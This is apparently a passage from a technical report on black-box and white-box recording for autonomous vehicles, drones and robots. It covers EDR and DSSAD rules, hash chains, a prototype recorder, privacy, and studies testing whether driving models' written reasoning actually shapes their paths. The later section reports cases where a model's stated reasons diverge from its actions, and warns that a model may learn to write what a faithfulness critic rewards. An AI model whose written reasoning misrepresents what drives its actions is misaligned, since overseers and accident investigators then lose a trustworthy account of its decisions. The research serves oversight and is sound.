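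The Swiss aviation office now requires repeated inspections of Matternet's parachute system, and Matternet uses software to check the log of every flight for errors. These checks take time, and finding a fault can stop a programme. *Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)* (2010), from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reports that failed batteries in flight termination systems forced the Air Force to postpone tests of the cruise missile. Postponing the tests was much safer than flying a missile with dead termination batteries.

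The same arithmetic suggests that the Airspeeder's kill switch did not fail at random. It had passed its check on the ground, and the pilot lost control 65 seconds into the flight. Even if such a crude switch failed at random once in every ten hours, the chance of a failure in those 65 seconds would be about one in 550. More likely, the check missed an existing weakness, such as poor radio reception, or flying caused the fault, perhaps through vibration. The pilot also skipped a check that the operator's procedure called for in a low hover immediately after take-off, which might have revealed a problem while the aircraft was little more than a metre up.

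## What a black box records and how the record is protected

A flight recorder might have shown the AAIB why the Airspeeder's pilot lost control, but fitting one doesn't guarantee an answer. The recorder has to save the right signals, keep them through a crash and a power failure, and prevent anyone from changing them unnoticed.

### From sensor to protected memory

Designers first choose which signals to keep. A car's event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of data around a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule that lengthened the recording period for American cars, lists 15 items that every EDR must save. They include speed, accelerator position, whether the brake was on and when the front airbags fired.

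A drone with a watchdog needs to record other signals. In Johns Hopkins University's patent, the test payload can report the drone's position, its safety margin from each constraint, and a history of the watchdog's actions with their causes. These help explain why a drone left its range. If the recorded margin reached zero three seconds before the watchdog acted, the watchdog was slow. If the record still showed a margin of 50 metres when the drone left, the watchdog had the wrong position or the wrong boundary.

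The signals go into a ring buffer, a block of memory in which each new sample replaces the oldest. A buffer that holds 20 seconds of speed readings at ten samples a second has 201 slots, including one for each end of the interval. The 202nd sample overwrites the first, so the buffer always holds the latest 20 seconds and never runs out of space.

The buffer is in working memory, which is erased when the power fails, so a trigger makes the recorder copy it into permanent memory. On American cars, the recorder is usually triggered when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag fires. If an airbag fires, the recorder must lock the copy against overwriting. The rule doesn't require a lock after a lesser crash, so a later crash can overwrite the record.

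A crash can disconnect the battery before the recorder has finished copying, so capacitors have to supply the power. A capacitor with capacitance *C* that discharges from voltage *V*₁ to *V*₂ delivers this much energy:

*E* = ½*C*(*V*₁² − *V*₂²)

A recorder that draws half a watt and takes a tenth of a second to write its data uses 0.05 joules. To supply that energy while discharging from 25 to 10 volts, a reserve capacitor would need a capacitance of about 190 microfarads. If ten times as much data took ten times as long to write, it would need about 1,900 microfarads. The same reserve often has to fire the airbags too, so the recorder can't just use more of it.

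A longer recording is not always better protected. Ford told NHTSA that one of its 2007 cars could store more than 20 seconds of data in the engine's control computer, but that computer had no reserve power and did not meet the crash-survival requirements. Ford later moved the recording to the airbag control computer, which kept only five seconds. One of the 15 required data items is a yes-or-no entry that shows whether the recorder finished writing the file.

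The data must survive the standard American front and side crash tests, but the rule does not require a recorder to survive a fire or deep water. Aviation practice is stricter. The usual features of aircraft recorders include crash-survivable memory and an independent power supply, according to *WIP* (Setiadji, Anthi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a prototype car recorder.

### A shared clock

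Signals from different computers can be put in the right order reliably only if the computers' clocks agree. Suppose a car's brake computer records braking at 10.0 seconds, and its camera computer records a pedestrian appearing at 10.2. The car seems to have braked before the pedestrian appeared. But if the camera computer's clock is 0.3 seconds fast, the pedestrian appeared at 9.9, and the car may have braked in response.

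Clocks drift apart unless something corrects them. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day. A computer can measure the difference between its clock and another computer's by exchanging two messages. Suppose the recorder sends a message at 10.000 seconds, and the camera computer receives it at 10.052 by its own clock. The camera computer replies at 10.053, and the reply arrives at 10.005 by the recorder's clock. The camera's clock appears to be 52 milliseconds ahead based on the first message and 48 based on the reply. The average, 50 milliseconds, is how far ahead it is, provided the messages took equally long in each direction.

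EDRs time their samples less precisely. Under the American rule, the sample labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 22 metres in that time. The amended rule requires five times as many samples a second but keeps the same timing tolerance. NHTSA expects the more frequent sampling to make the order of events clearer, though it concedes that it may not be possible to truly synchronise data from the vehicle's network.

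### Harm without a hard impact

A trigger based on a sudden change in speed can miss a collision with a pedestrian. If an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 30 km/h hits a 75-kilogram person, who ends up moving at the car's speed, the car slows by:

30 × 75/(1,800 + 75) = 1.2 km/h

The trigger requires a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. By the same calculation, the car would have to be travelling at 200 km/h for the impact alone to reach it. Hard braking doesn't reach it either, because a car decelerating at 8 metres per second squared loses only 4.3 km/h in that time. A car that brakes sharply for no reason and makes a motorcyclist behind it fall might therefore leave no EDR record.

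An individual commenter and two insurance-industry research bodies raised the pedestrian problem with NHTSA. The research bodies suggested using automatic emergency braking as an extra trigger for recording. The agency replied that such changes were outside the scope of that rule.

Even if the impact in the Cruise crash had triggered an EDR, the required speed and brake data would have ended at the moment of impact, almost two seconds before the dragging began. Exponent could reconstruct the dragging because Cruise's car had recorded much more than an EDR does. A robotaxi that stalls in front of an ambulance would not trigger an EDR, because there is no impact.

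Designers can add triggers for light contact, a watchdog intervention, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, or a request from a passenger or remote operator. Extra triggers fill the memory faster. If a recorder has room for ten events and hard braking triggers it five times a day, it fills up in two days. It must then stop recording or overwrite earlier events, so designers have to decide which events to lock against overwriting.

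### Why recorders keep little video

Recording every event in full would avoid the trigger problem, and this is practical for ordinary vehicle signals, which need little storage. Two hundred 8-byte signals, each sampled 100 times a second, produce 160,000 bytes a second. Video from eight cameras, with each stream compressed to 8 megabits a second, produces 8 million bytes a second, 50 times as much.

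| Recording | 200 signals | Eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.8 MB | 240 MB |
| One hour | 0.6 GB | 29 GB |
| One car, 20 hours | 12 GB | 576 GB |
| 1,000 cars, 20 hours each | 12 TB | 576 TB |

A 128 GB memory chip would hold about 220 hours of signals but less than four and a half hours of video. Flash memory also wears out as it is rewritten. If the chip could withstand 3,000 complete rewrites, continuous video would wear it out after about 13,000 hours, which is less than two years for a robotaxi driving 20 hours a day. If the car sent the video to the company's servers instead, the company would have to store it there and pay for a fast mobile connection.

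Recorders therefore tend to keep video in a short ring buffer and save only clips around a trigger. The 128 GB chip would hold more than 500 clips of 30 seconds each. That capacity depends on compression, which discards fine detail, so a clip may differ slightly from the images the driving software received.

EDRs record far less data. NHTSA calculates that the seven signals affected by its 2024 rule need 1,330 extra data points per crash, or about 1.3 kilobytes. Eight cameras would produce that much in less than a fifth of a millisecond. Some manufacturers record more than the rule requires. General Motors said its latest recorder, which saves 46 signals, would need 8,260 bytes per event instead of 720, with room for three events.

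### What the rules require

Some rules require a short, detailed record of a crash. Others require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which keeps a long, sparse log of the automated system.

| Rule | What the vehicle must store | Start date | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US EDR rule, original | Speed, accelerator and brake for 5 seconds before a crash, twice a second | September 2012 | Often misses the start of the driver's response |
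| US EDR rule, amended | The same signals for 20 seconds, ten times a second | In stages, September 2028 to September 2031 | No record of whether a person or software was driving |
| UN Regulation No. 160 (EDR) | 23 pre-crash items, for at least 5 seconds, twice a second | In Europe, July 2022 for new models and July 2024 for all new cars | A short record tied to a crash |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (DSSAD) | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and failures, each with a time to the second | January 2021 | Covers only automated lane-keeping, with no continuous speed data |
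| China's GB 44497-2024 | Times of system events, and fuller data around a collision | January 2026 | Excludes ordinary driver assistance |
| UN automated-driving rules | Data to support monitoring and reporting in service | Adopted June 2026, not yet in force | A duty to report does not by itself set a duration or sampling rate |

The American rule applies only to cars whose makers choose to fit an EDR, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one. Its weight limits exclude some heavy electric vehicles. A recorder that saves engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control or steering must save those signals for the same period as vehicle speed.

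The case for recording 20 seconds comes from a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA. A five-second record missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at junctions and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. In data from cars that had recorded ordinary driving for months, 20 seconds covered the driver's actions in at least 90% of cases for each type of crash. Junctions required the longest record, because a driver may take several seconds to approach and several more to cross.

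SAE International's EDR committee objected that the study measured how long drivers' actions last but did not show that more data would help investigators find the causes of crashes. General Motors thought eight seconds was enough. These objections have some force, because NHTSA could not estimate how many deaths or injuries the longer record would prevent, and many of the extra seconds will show a car travelling steadily. But an investigator who wants to know whether a car ran a red light needs a record of the approach to the junction as well as the impact.

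The dispute then moved to timing. In December 2024, NHTSA gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. It saw no compelling reason to phase the rule in and dismissed the concern that companies would switch their recorders off. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) reversed that position. It requires a quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped production to comply in the year from September 2028, then half, three-quarters and finally all of it from September 2031. The agency now accepts that a faster schedule might lead some companies to disable their recorders. It estimates that compliance will cost $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder and that the delay will save the industry $36 million to $90 million. Safety campaigners replied that compliance needs only minor software work and a little extra memory.

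A DSSAD helps show whether a person or the automated system was driving, which an EDR record can leave unclear. If the EDR shows no braking before a crash, a human driver may have been distracted, or the automated system's software may have missed the obstacle. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the DSSAD records when the system switched on or off, why it switched off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began a minimal risk manoeuvre. It also records when the EDR was triggered, which helps investigators match the two records.

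This log needs little space. A note to the regulation treats 2,500 entries as about six months of use, and at 16 bytes each they would occupy 40 kilobytes. The recorder overwrites the oldest entries first, and investigators must be able to read the data after a standard crash test, even if the car's main power has failed. Timestamps accurate only to about a second are a weakness. In the Cruise crash, the impact, the first stop and the start of the pull-over all happened within two seconds, so such timestamps could not show how long the car had stood still.

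China's mandatory standard for cars with automated driving systems, GB 44497-2024, combines the two approaches. It requires a log of events such as activation and takeover requests, plus fuller data on the car and its surroundings when a collision occurs. Unlike a speed trace or a DSSAD entry, those data can show what was near the car. A separate Chinese standard for ordinary crash recorders requires at least five seconds of data at two samples a second.

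The UN's 2026 rules on fully automated driving require manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach a safe stop, so they need data that reveal the failure. In May 2026, before the UN vote, NHTSA wrote that the global regulation might include DSSAD requirements, and that an American vote in favour would oblige the agency to begin a separate rulemaking. NHTSA still treats EDR and DSSAD as separate systems. American cars may therefore have an EDR that records 20 seconds of speed data while no federal rule yet requires a log of whether the person or the system was driving.

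### What drones log

Most small drones have no crash-protected recorder. The American remote identification rule requires most drones to broadcast their identity, position, height and speed every second, along with the position of the control station or take-off point. It does not require drones to store this data, so the record depends on someone receiving and saving the signal.

Many autopilots keep detailed logs because engineers need them for maintenance and tuning. PX4 and ArduPilot, the common open-source programs for Pixhawk autopilots, normally start logging when the operator arms the motors and stop when the operator disarms them. The log typically includes position, attitude, motor commands, battery voltage and changes of flight mode. The autopilot usually stores it on a removable memory card. A hard crash can break the card or throw it out of the drone, and a sudden loss of power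 can erase the most recent data before the autopilot saves it.

On a test range, a second copy on the ground, like the one in Johns Hopkins University's patent, reduces the risk of losing the record. The ground copy is most useful for the last seconds of a flight that ends in a crash. If the drone comes back, its on-board copy can fill any gaps in the data received by radio.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

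A record also needs protection from tampering and copying. According to Setiadji and colleagues, a 2022 study by Kurachi and colleagues found that an attacker could alter or overwrite EDR data, or feed a recorder false messages through the car's network. An engineering group told NHTSA that someone could delete or copy crash data through the diagnostic port, and asked the agency to require a standard that locks the data with encrypted keys. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of the rule.

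A hash chain can reveal that someone changed a record, but it cannot prevent the change. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code called a digest. In the chain, each entry's digest depends on both the entry and the previous digest.

A toy version uses two-digit digests. It computes each new digest by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding 7 times the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. The entries are three speeds in km/h, and the starting digest is 11. The first speed is 30, so the calculation is 3 × 11 + 7 × 30 = 243, which gives a digest of 43.

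| Entry | Original speed | Original digest | Digest if someone changes the second speed to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 28 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 12 | 59 | 49 |

If a forger changes only the speed, the stored digest is still 25, but recalculating it gives 55. Replacing 25 with 55 makes the third digest wrong. The forger can recalculate that one too, but the chain then ends in 49, and anyone who kept the original final digest of 59 will notice. With two-digit digests, a forger could easily find another speed that gives the same result. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one.

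The final digest has to be somewhere the forger cannot reach. A car could send it to an outside party every minute, or sign it with a key held in a protected chip. Stanford's *"Black Box" for Automated Vehicle Data* describes a distributed audit trail for vehicle data and software. The trail is meant to protect against deliberate tampering and trusted staff who install an incompatible software version by mistake.

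A hash chain works with a ring buffer if the recorder keeps the digest that came just before the oldest surviving entry, since that digest is needed to check the entry.

A valid chain does not prove that the record is complete. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and only an outside copy of the later digest would reveal the loss. The chain also cannot show that a camera was disconnected or that designers left out an important signal. If a satellite receiver reports a wrong position, the chain preserves the error. Setiadji and colleagues similarly criticize AVGuard, a 2021 design that uses hash chains to protect the logs of automated-driving software, for trusting every module that sends it data.

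### The VehicleSec prototype

Setiadji and colleagues built a recorder designed to check where its data come from, and presented it at the USENIX VehicleSec symposium in August 2025. It uses a Raspberry Pi 5 and a satellite receiver, and its parts cost less than £120. It connects to the car's CAN bus, the network that carries short messages between the car's control computers. CAN messages have no timestamps, so the recorder labels each one with the time from its own clock, the satellite time and the car's position.

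The recorder checks a control computer using a diagnostic procedure that many cars already support. The computer sends a number called a seed, the recorder calculates a matching key, and the computer grants access and reports its firmware version. The recorder logs the whole exchange. In a test with three simulated control computers, an unauthorised one either failed to respond or reported the wrong version.

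This check is weaker than it sounds because the seed and key prove the recorder's identity to the control computer, but not the control computer's identity to the recorder. An impostor computer could accept any key and send a copied version number. The recorder also raised no alarm when it logged the unauthorised computer, so someone would have to find the problem in the log later.

The team tested the logging with a truck-driving game, which supplied data to a real instrument panel and produced about 500 messages a second. A 17-minute drive filled 65 megabytes. Each message contained up to 8 bytes but took almost 130 bytes to log, because every entry repeats the time and position. The team does not explain why a five-minute log of a stationary vehicle took up almost three times as much space per minute as two half-hour logs.

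They then connected one, two or three transmitters, each sending 6,000 messages at a rate of 1,000 a second.

| Messages per second | Runs with losses | Messages lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 7 of 9 | 56 | 0.05% |
| 3,000 | 5 of 5 | 983 | 1.1% |

Setiadji and colleagues call the performance robust at up to 2,000 messages a second, but the recorder lost messages in most runs at that rate. At 3,000, unexplained messages with the identifier 4 also appeared in every run. The losses at 2,000 are small, and cars repeat many signals often enough for an investigator to fill a gap, but a single missing command could still matter. The margin may also be narrower than it appears from the game, because a CAN bus at the speed the researchers used can carry almost 4,000 full-length messages a second.

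The timestamps are an improvement on a log with no clock, but the published examples show only whole seconds. At 500 messages a second, hundreds share the same timestamp, so an investigator must rely on their order in the file. The team did not test the prototype in a real car and left the protection of the log, crash-resistant memory and privacy to future work. The prototype is a cheap and useful network logger, but it lacks the protection expected of a black box.

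### The privacy case against continuous recording

The prototype also shows why continuous recording worries privacy advocates. It attaches a position to every message, and Setiadji and colleagues hid some of the digits in one published entry to protect a contributor's privacy. A few weeks of such data would reveal where a driver lives, works and sees a doctor. Cameras also record people outside the car, who have not agreed to this and may not know it is happening.

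Critics also fear that recorders will gradually collect more data. When NHTSA first proposed EDR rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argued that data collection should have a specific purpose and warned against expanding it step by step. NHTSA had proposed recording eight seconds of data but settled on five in 2006. SAE later said this balanced useful data against the driver's privacy, whereas NHTSA says a longer recording risked overloading the recorder's processor. The carmakers' trade association objected that recording 20 seconds would capture a lot of driver behaviour that had little to do with the cause of a crash.

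An anonymous commenter asked NHTSA for clear limits on third-party access to data from event data recorders (EDRs) and for strong data security. NHTSA replied that existing protections were sufficient. It said that an EDR stores no personally identifiable data and continually overwrites its buffer unless a crash triggers it. It also pointed to the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, under which the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Others need consent, a court order or another legal exception to access them, such as the one for safety research that does not identify the owner.

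The argument that overwriting and driver ownership of the data protect privacy is fairly convincing for a record of speed and braking in the 20 seconds before a crash. That record does not include a location, and most drivers will never have a crash that saves it. The argument does not apply to a recorder that continuously stores positions or video, because overwriting protects nobody if the company has already copied the data to its servers. Driver ownership also does little for a pedestrian in the picture, or for a robotaxi passenger who doesn't own the car.

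Designers can narrow the conflict by keeping some types of data longer than others. A DSSAD log could be kept for six months, since it contains little more than times and changes of control. Video could stay in a 30-minute ring buffer, which would need 14.4 GB for eight cameras. The recorder would save the video only after a trigger or a request from someone at the scene. This would have worked well for the Cruise crash, where remote staff connected within five seconds. It would have worked less well for the Waymo that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, because the buffer would have overwritten the start of the delay unless someone had saved it within 30 minutes.

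## Recording why the system acted as it did

Even video from every camera may not show why a vehicle crashed. Suppose a robotaxi is passing a cyclist when it swerves 1.5 metres to the left and scrapes a van in the next lane. The video, speed and steering angle fit at least four explanations. The software may have failed to detect the van. It may have detected everything but wrongly predicted that the cyclist would turn across the car's path. It may have detected and predicted everything correctly but selected swerving over braking. Or it may have planned a gentle half-metre move that the steering system carried out badly.

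| Fault | What the internal data would show | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The van is missing from the list of detected objects, or has a very low confidence | Sensors or perception software |
| Wrong prediction | Both objects are in the right place, but the cyclist's predicted path crosses the car's lane | Prediction software |
| Bad choice | Objects and predictions are right, but swerving has a better score than braking | Scores or rules |
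| Bad execution | The chosen path moves the car 0.5 metres, not 1.5 | Steering or its controller |

A black-box record that includes the commands can expose the steering fault, because an investigator can compare the commands with what the wheels did. The other three faults could all produce the same command, so an investigator needs a white-box record to tell them apart.

The record should include the options the software considered as well as the one it chose. If the software never considered braking, changing how it scored the options would not have made it brake. The record should also identify the active rule, since a rule requiring 1.5 metres of clearance from cyclists might have excluded gentler moves before the software scored them. It should include the software version too, because the company may update its fleet before the investigation starts, and the new version may not repeat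 the mistake.

### TACE and cognitive instrumentation

TACE's white-box testing, still unfinished in 2018, was meant to produce this kind of record. In 2015, Scheidt and colleagues planned to add it so that range staff could follow why the software made its decisions during a test, but they called finding the cause of a behaviour "a significant challenge". Yet their paper also lists mechanisms for capturing white-box data among TACE's existing features. Both statements may be true, because capturing internal data is easier than working out what they mean. In 2018, Lutz and colleagues still had to establish which data they would need.

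The Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which its 2025 guidebook describes as an emerging way to see how an autonomous system perceives, reasons and plans. Developers add tools that log the sensor readings, the software's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers then display the data, for example by highlighting where the software was uncertain, and vary the test conditions to see how it responds.

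The department wants testers to be able to distinguish coding errors from inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. If the van was missing from the object list, for instance, they could check whether the laser scanner had registered it. If it had, the perception network may have been trained on too few vans of that shape, or a coding error may have deleted a correct detection.

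The guidebook gives little practical help with this. The department acknowledges that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. It also warns that the volume of data may overwhelm testers, and that the data may still not make an AI component understandable.

The term is older than the guidebook. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, trace it to a 2018 study by Haugh, Sparrow and Tate. They argue that a system should record its own data because human observers' notes are too coarse. The software may register differences between two situations that a person would describe in the same words, so its behaviour can seem random when it is not. The minimum is a record of the inputs and the resulting behaviour, but testers need the steps in between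 to find where an error began. They also need those steps after a success, to judge whether it came from a good decision or a lucky mistake.

Porter and colleagues also report that some military programmes, to protect their algorithms, refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let anyone instrument them. Software that its developer understands well can then be a black box to its testers. They therefore want testers to have rights to the decision processes and to the data those processes generate. They do not name the programmes or say how many there were, so the size of the problem is unclear.

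They argue for these rights because no one can test every situation. Testers have to predict how a system will behave in conditions they never tried, so they need to know what information it uses to make decisions. Porter and colleagues give the example of a car trained on roads with kerbs, where the ground rises at the edge. The car may learn to look for the rise and pass every test, then drive off a cliff because the ground there falls away. More tests on roads with kerbs would make the testers more confident without revealing the flaw.

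### What a log explains in each kind of autonomy

Rules and state machines are the easiest to explain. An investigator who has the right version of the rules can trace the whole path to a decision from a log of the inputs, the current state and each transition. For the six-state ModelGraph example, the log would need only six bits per cycle, one for each condition. If the watchdog lost its active state, the log would show that all six conditions were false. The positions and program switches would show why they were false, but the log would not explain why an engineer had written the conditions that way.

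A scored planner compares several possible actions, so its log has to include the parts of each score. Suppose the robotaxi's planner multiplies the estimated probability of a collision by 100, adds a penalty for discomfort, and chooses the action with the lowest total.

| Option | Estimated collision probability | Discomfort penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | 0.30 | 0 | 30 |
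| Brake | 0.04 | 9 | 13 |
| Swerve | 0.02 | 10 | 12 |

Swerving wins by one point. The video shows a van in the next lane, so a realistic collision probability for the swerve might be 0.90. That raises the swerve's total to 100, so braking wins. With the right estimate, the planner would have chosen correctly, so the investigator can look for the fault in perception or prediction.

The simulated actors that APL used while developing TACE were even simpler to analyse. Scheidt and colleagues explain that each actor's decision was a polynomial function of its current estimate of its surroundings. The actors did not plan ahead, and they kept only the newest information about each object. A log of each actor's estimates, together with the formula, would be enough to recalculate any decision.

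Many systems use neural networks for some tasks and pass readable results between them. Porter and colleagues describe a vision system in which one network finds edges, another joins them into corners, and later ones build shapes and recognise objects. If the edges in the log are correct but the shapes are wrong, the error began between those two stages. Testers can find it by working backwards through the stages and varying the recorded inputs. Uber's test car in Tempe kept readable data of this kind, which investigators could use without decoding a network. With such a log, investigators can narrow the search to one network, but they cannot tell from it why that network made the mistake.

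An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a driving path, with no readable intermediate stages. Porter and colleagues say it is unclear what such a system should record beyond its inputs and output. Researchers can map which parts of an image influence the result, or link activity inside the network to labelled features, but in 2020 this was laborious and had mixed success. An investigator can also edit the recorded input, for example by removing a cyclist, and run the network again. If the new path no longer swerves, the cyclist's presence in the image affected the original path, but the test cannot show whether the network recognised a cyclist or reacted to a patch of bright clothing.

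### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a rugged unit that continuously records sensor inputs, motor commands and relevant internal data, including the AI's high-level decisions. Like a car's event data recorder, it timestamps each record and overwrites the oldest ones.

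*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers robots with an ethical governor, a module that checks proposed actions against ethical rules. A recording of the module's internal states just before an accident should let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the module uses readable rules, but much less so if it is a neural network. The paper leaves open what data to record, how often and for how long, and how to protect people's privacy.

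Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft open standard for such recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The standard covers sensor data, motor data and control decisions, and allows the recorder to be a separate device or a software module. A software module is cheaper, but it may stop working if the robot's computer fails.

Researchers have also tested the recorder in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of a series staged for the RoboTIPS research project, in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses and examined the recorder's log to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The organisers of a staged accident know what really happened,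 so they can check the investigators' answers. But an exoskeleton doesn't have to predict traffic, so the trial is weak evidence that the same recorder could show why a robotaxi swerved.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, covers transparency more broadly. It defines separate levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A robot that explains itself in simple language but keeps no log can therefore score well for users and badly for investigators. Buyers and regulators can use the standard to specify how much transparency they want, but they have to decide for themselves which level a particular machine needs.

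### Cars that write out their reasons

Some newer driving software produces what seems to be a written explanation of its decisions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a driving path. The text, which NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation", links a driving decision to its causes. For example, it might link nudging left to a stopped truck blocking the right side of the lane.

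NVIDIA first trained the model on examples of such reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the text and make it match the path. The company reports that the second stage improved the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, by 45% and its consistency with the path by 37%. Better consistency makes the text a more accurate description of the path, but it does not show that the text caused the path.

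Alpamayo's design means the path can follow the images regardless of the written reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the language component processes the images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, then generates the reasoning. A separate action component uses the internal data from these inputs and the reasoning to produce the path. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, the path in some other designs does not explicitly depend on the written reasoning.

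An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests this by editing the reasoning of four models while keeping the images the same. The researchers deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless characters, negated the decision, rewrote it or substituted one from another scene. They then measured how far the predicted path moved on average.

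Even a harmless rewording can move the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each edit. They also blanked the cameras to see how large the edits' effects were by comparison. The tests used 799 scenes from the driving dataset DriveLM and 349 events from another, PhysicalAI-AV, with three runs for each.

| Model and data | Shift when text is deleted | Shift when decision is rewritten | Shift when cameras are blank |
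|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, but the largest shift in its path was about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras. Deleting its text moved the path hardly any further than rewording it.

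The comparison with blank cameras gives only a rough sense of scale. A car that switches from nudging left to nudging right may need to move only a metre or so, while a car with no images has lost almost all the information it uses to drive. The edited text also contradicts the camera images, and a safe planner should ignore a false statement that the road is clear. But if the planner ignores the text, an investigator can't rely on it to explain the car's path.

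Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went in the direction they stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of the 202 DriveLM scenes where it stated left or right. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. This probably understates Alpamayo's accuracy, because the test used only the side on which the path ended. A car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

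AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated direction, yet changing the stated decision had a fairly small effect on the path. This is probably because the images shape both. An investigator who saw text and path agree in a hundred logs could easily be misled into thinking that the text controlled the path.

In a third test, the researchers removed the object that a model had named as its reason from the images. They prepared 425 such cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which suggests that the text reflects what is in view. However, the new path did not always match the new reasoning, and Manalu and colleagues do not say how often the two differed.

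Other experiments on Alpamayo have had mixed results. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and its path did not change. This was a single scene, so it shows that the model can ignore its reasoning but not how often it does. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a set of driving-simulator tests, which found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning influences its actions, while ORION's accompanies its actions without influencing them. Both findings are consistent with the larger study by Manalu and colleagues if Alpamayo's reasoning has a real but limited influence on its actions.

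Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. The general-purpose model it was built on scored 70.6%. Formatting may explain part of the gap, because the test counted unreadable answers as wrong.

Across all 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the predicted paths (*r* = −0.1). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Still, the result doesn't support judging a model's driving by how well it answers questions about causes.

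*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment in which small changes to the camera images altered the driving actions of Alpamayo-R1, sometimes causing collisions, while its written reasoning stayed the same. An investigator reading a log of that reasoning would have found the same explanation for a safe run and a crash.

Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 without the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA credits with improving consistency. Alpamayo-1.5 had this training, and its path responded more reliably to changes in meaning, so the training may help. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) goes further by rewarding a model for faithful reasoning as well as accurate paths, using a separate critic network to score faithfulness. The model may learn to write what the critic rewards, so researchers also need to edit its reasoning text and see whether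 the path changes.

Until such tests give better results, investigators should treat a written reason like a witness statement and check it against other evidence. If the written reason for a swerve is a stopped truck, they can look for the truck in the video, then remove it from the images and run the model again.

### What white-box recording costs

Recording can change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose a planner has to finish a new path every 100 milliseconds and normally takes 92. If logging adds 12 milliseconds, the planner misses its deadline, and the car may have to follow the old path for another cycle, or 1.5 metres at 15 metres a second. The Department of Defense warns that monitoring usually slows a running system, but gives no measurements. Removing the logging after testing is also risky, because the software on the road would then have different timing from the software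 that passed the tests.

The amount of data depends heavily on the type of autonomy. A planner that tracks 100 objects, predicts three paths for each and compares 500 options ten times a second might produce about 2 megabytes a second, roughly a quarter as much as compressed video from eight cameras. Saving only the ten best options would cut the total by more than half, but it might discard one that an investigator needs.

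Recording everything inside a large neural network is far less practical. A network with 36 layers, each producing 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of 3,000 pieces of image and text, would generate almost 900 megabytes per decision. It makes more sense to save the inputs and the exact software version, then recalculate the internal data after a crash.

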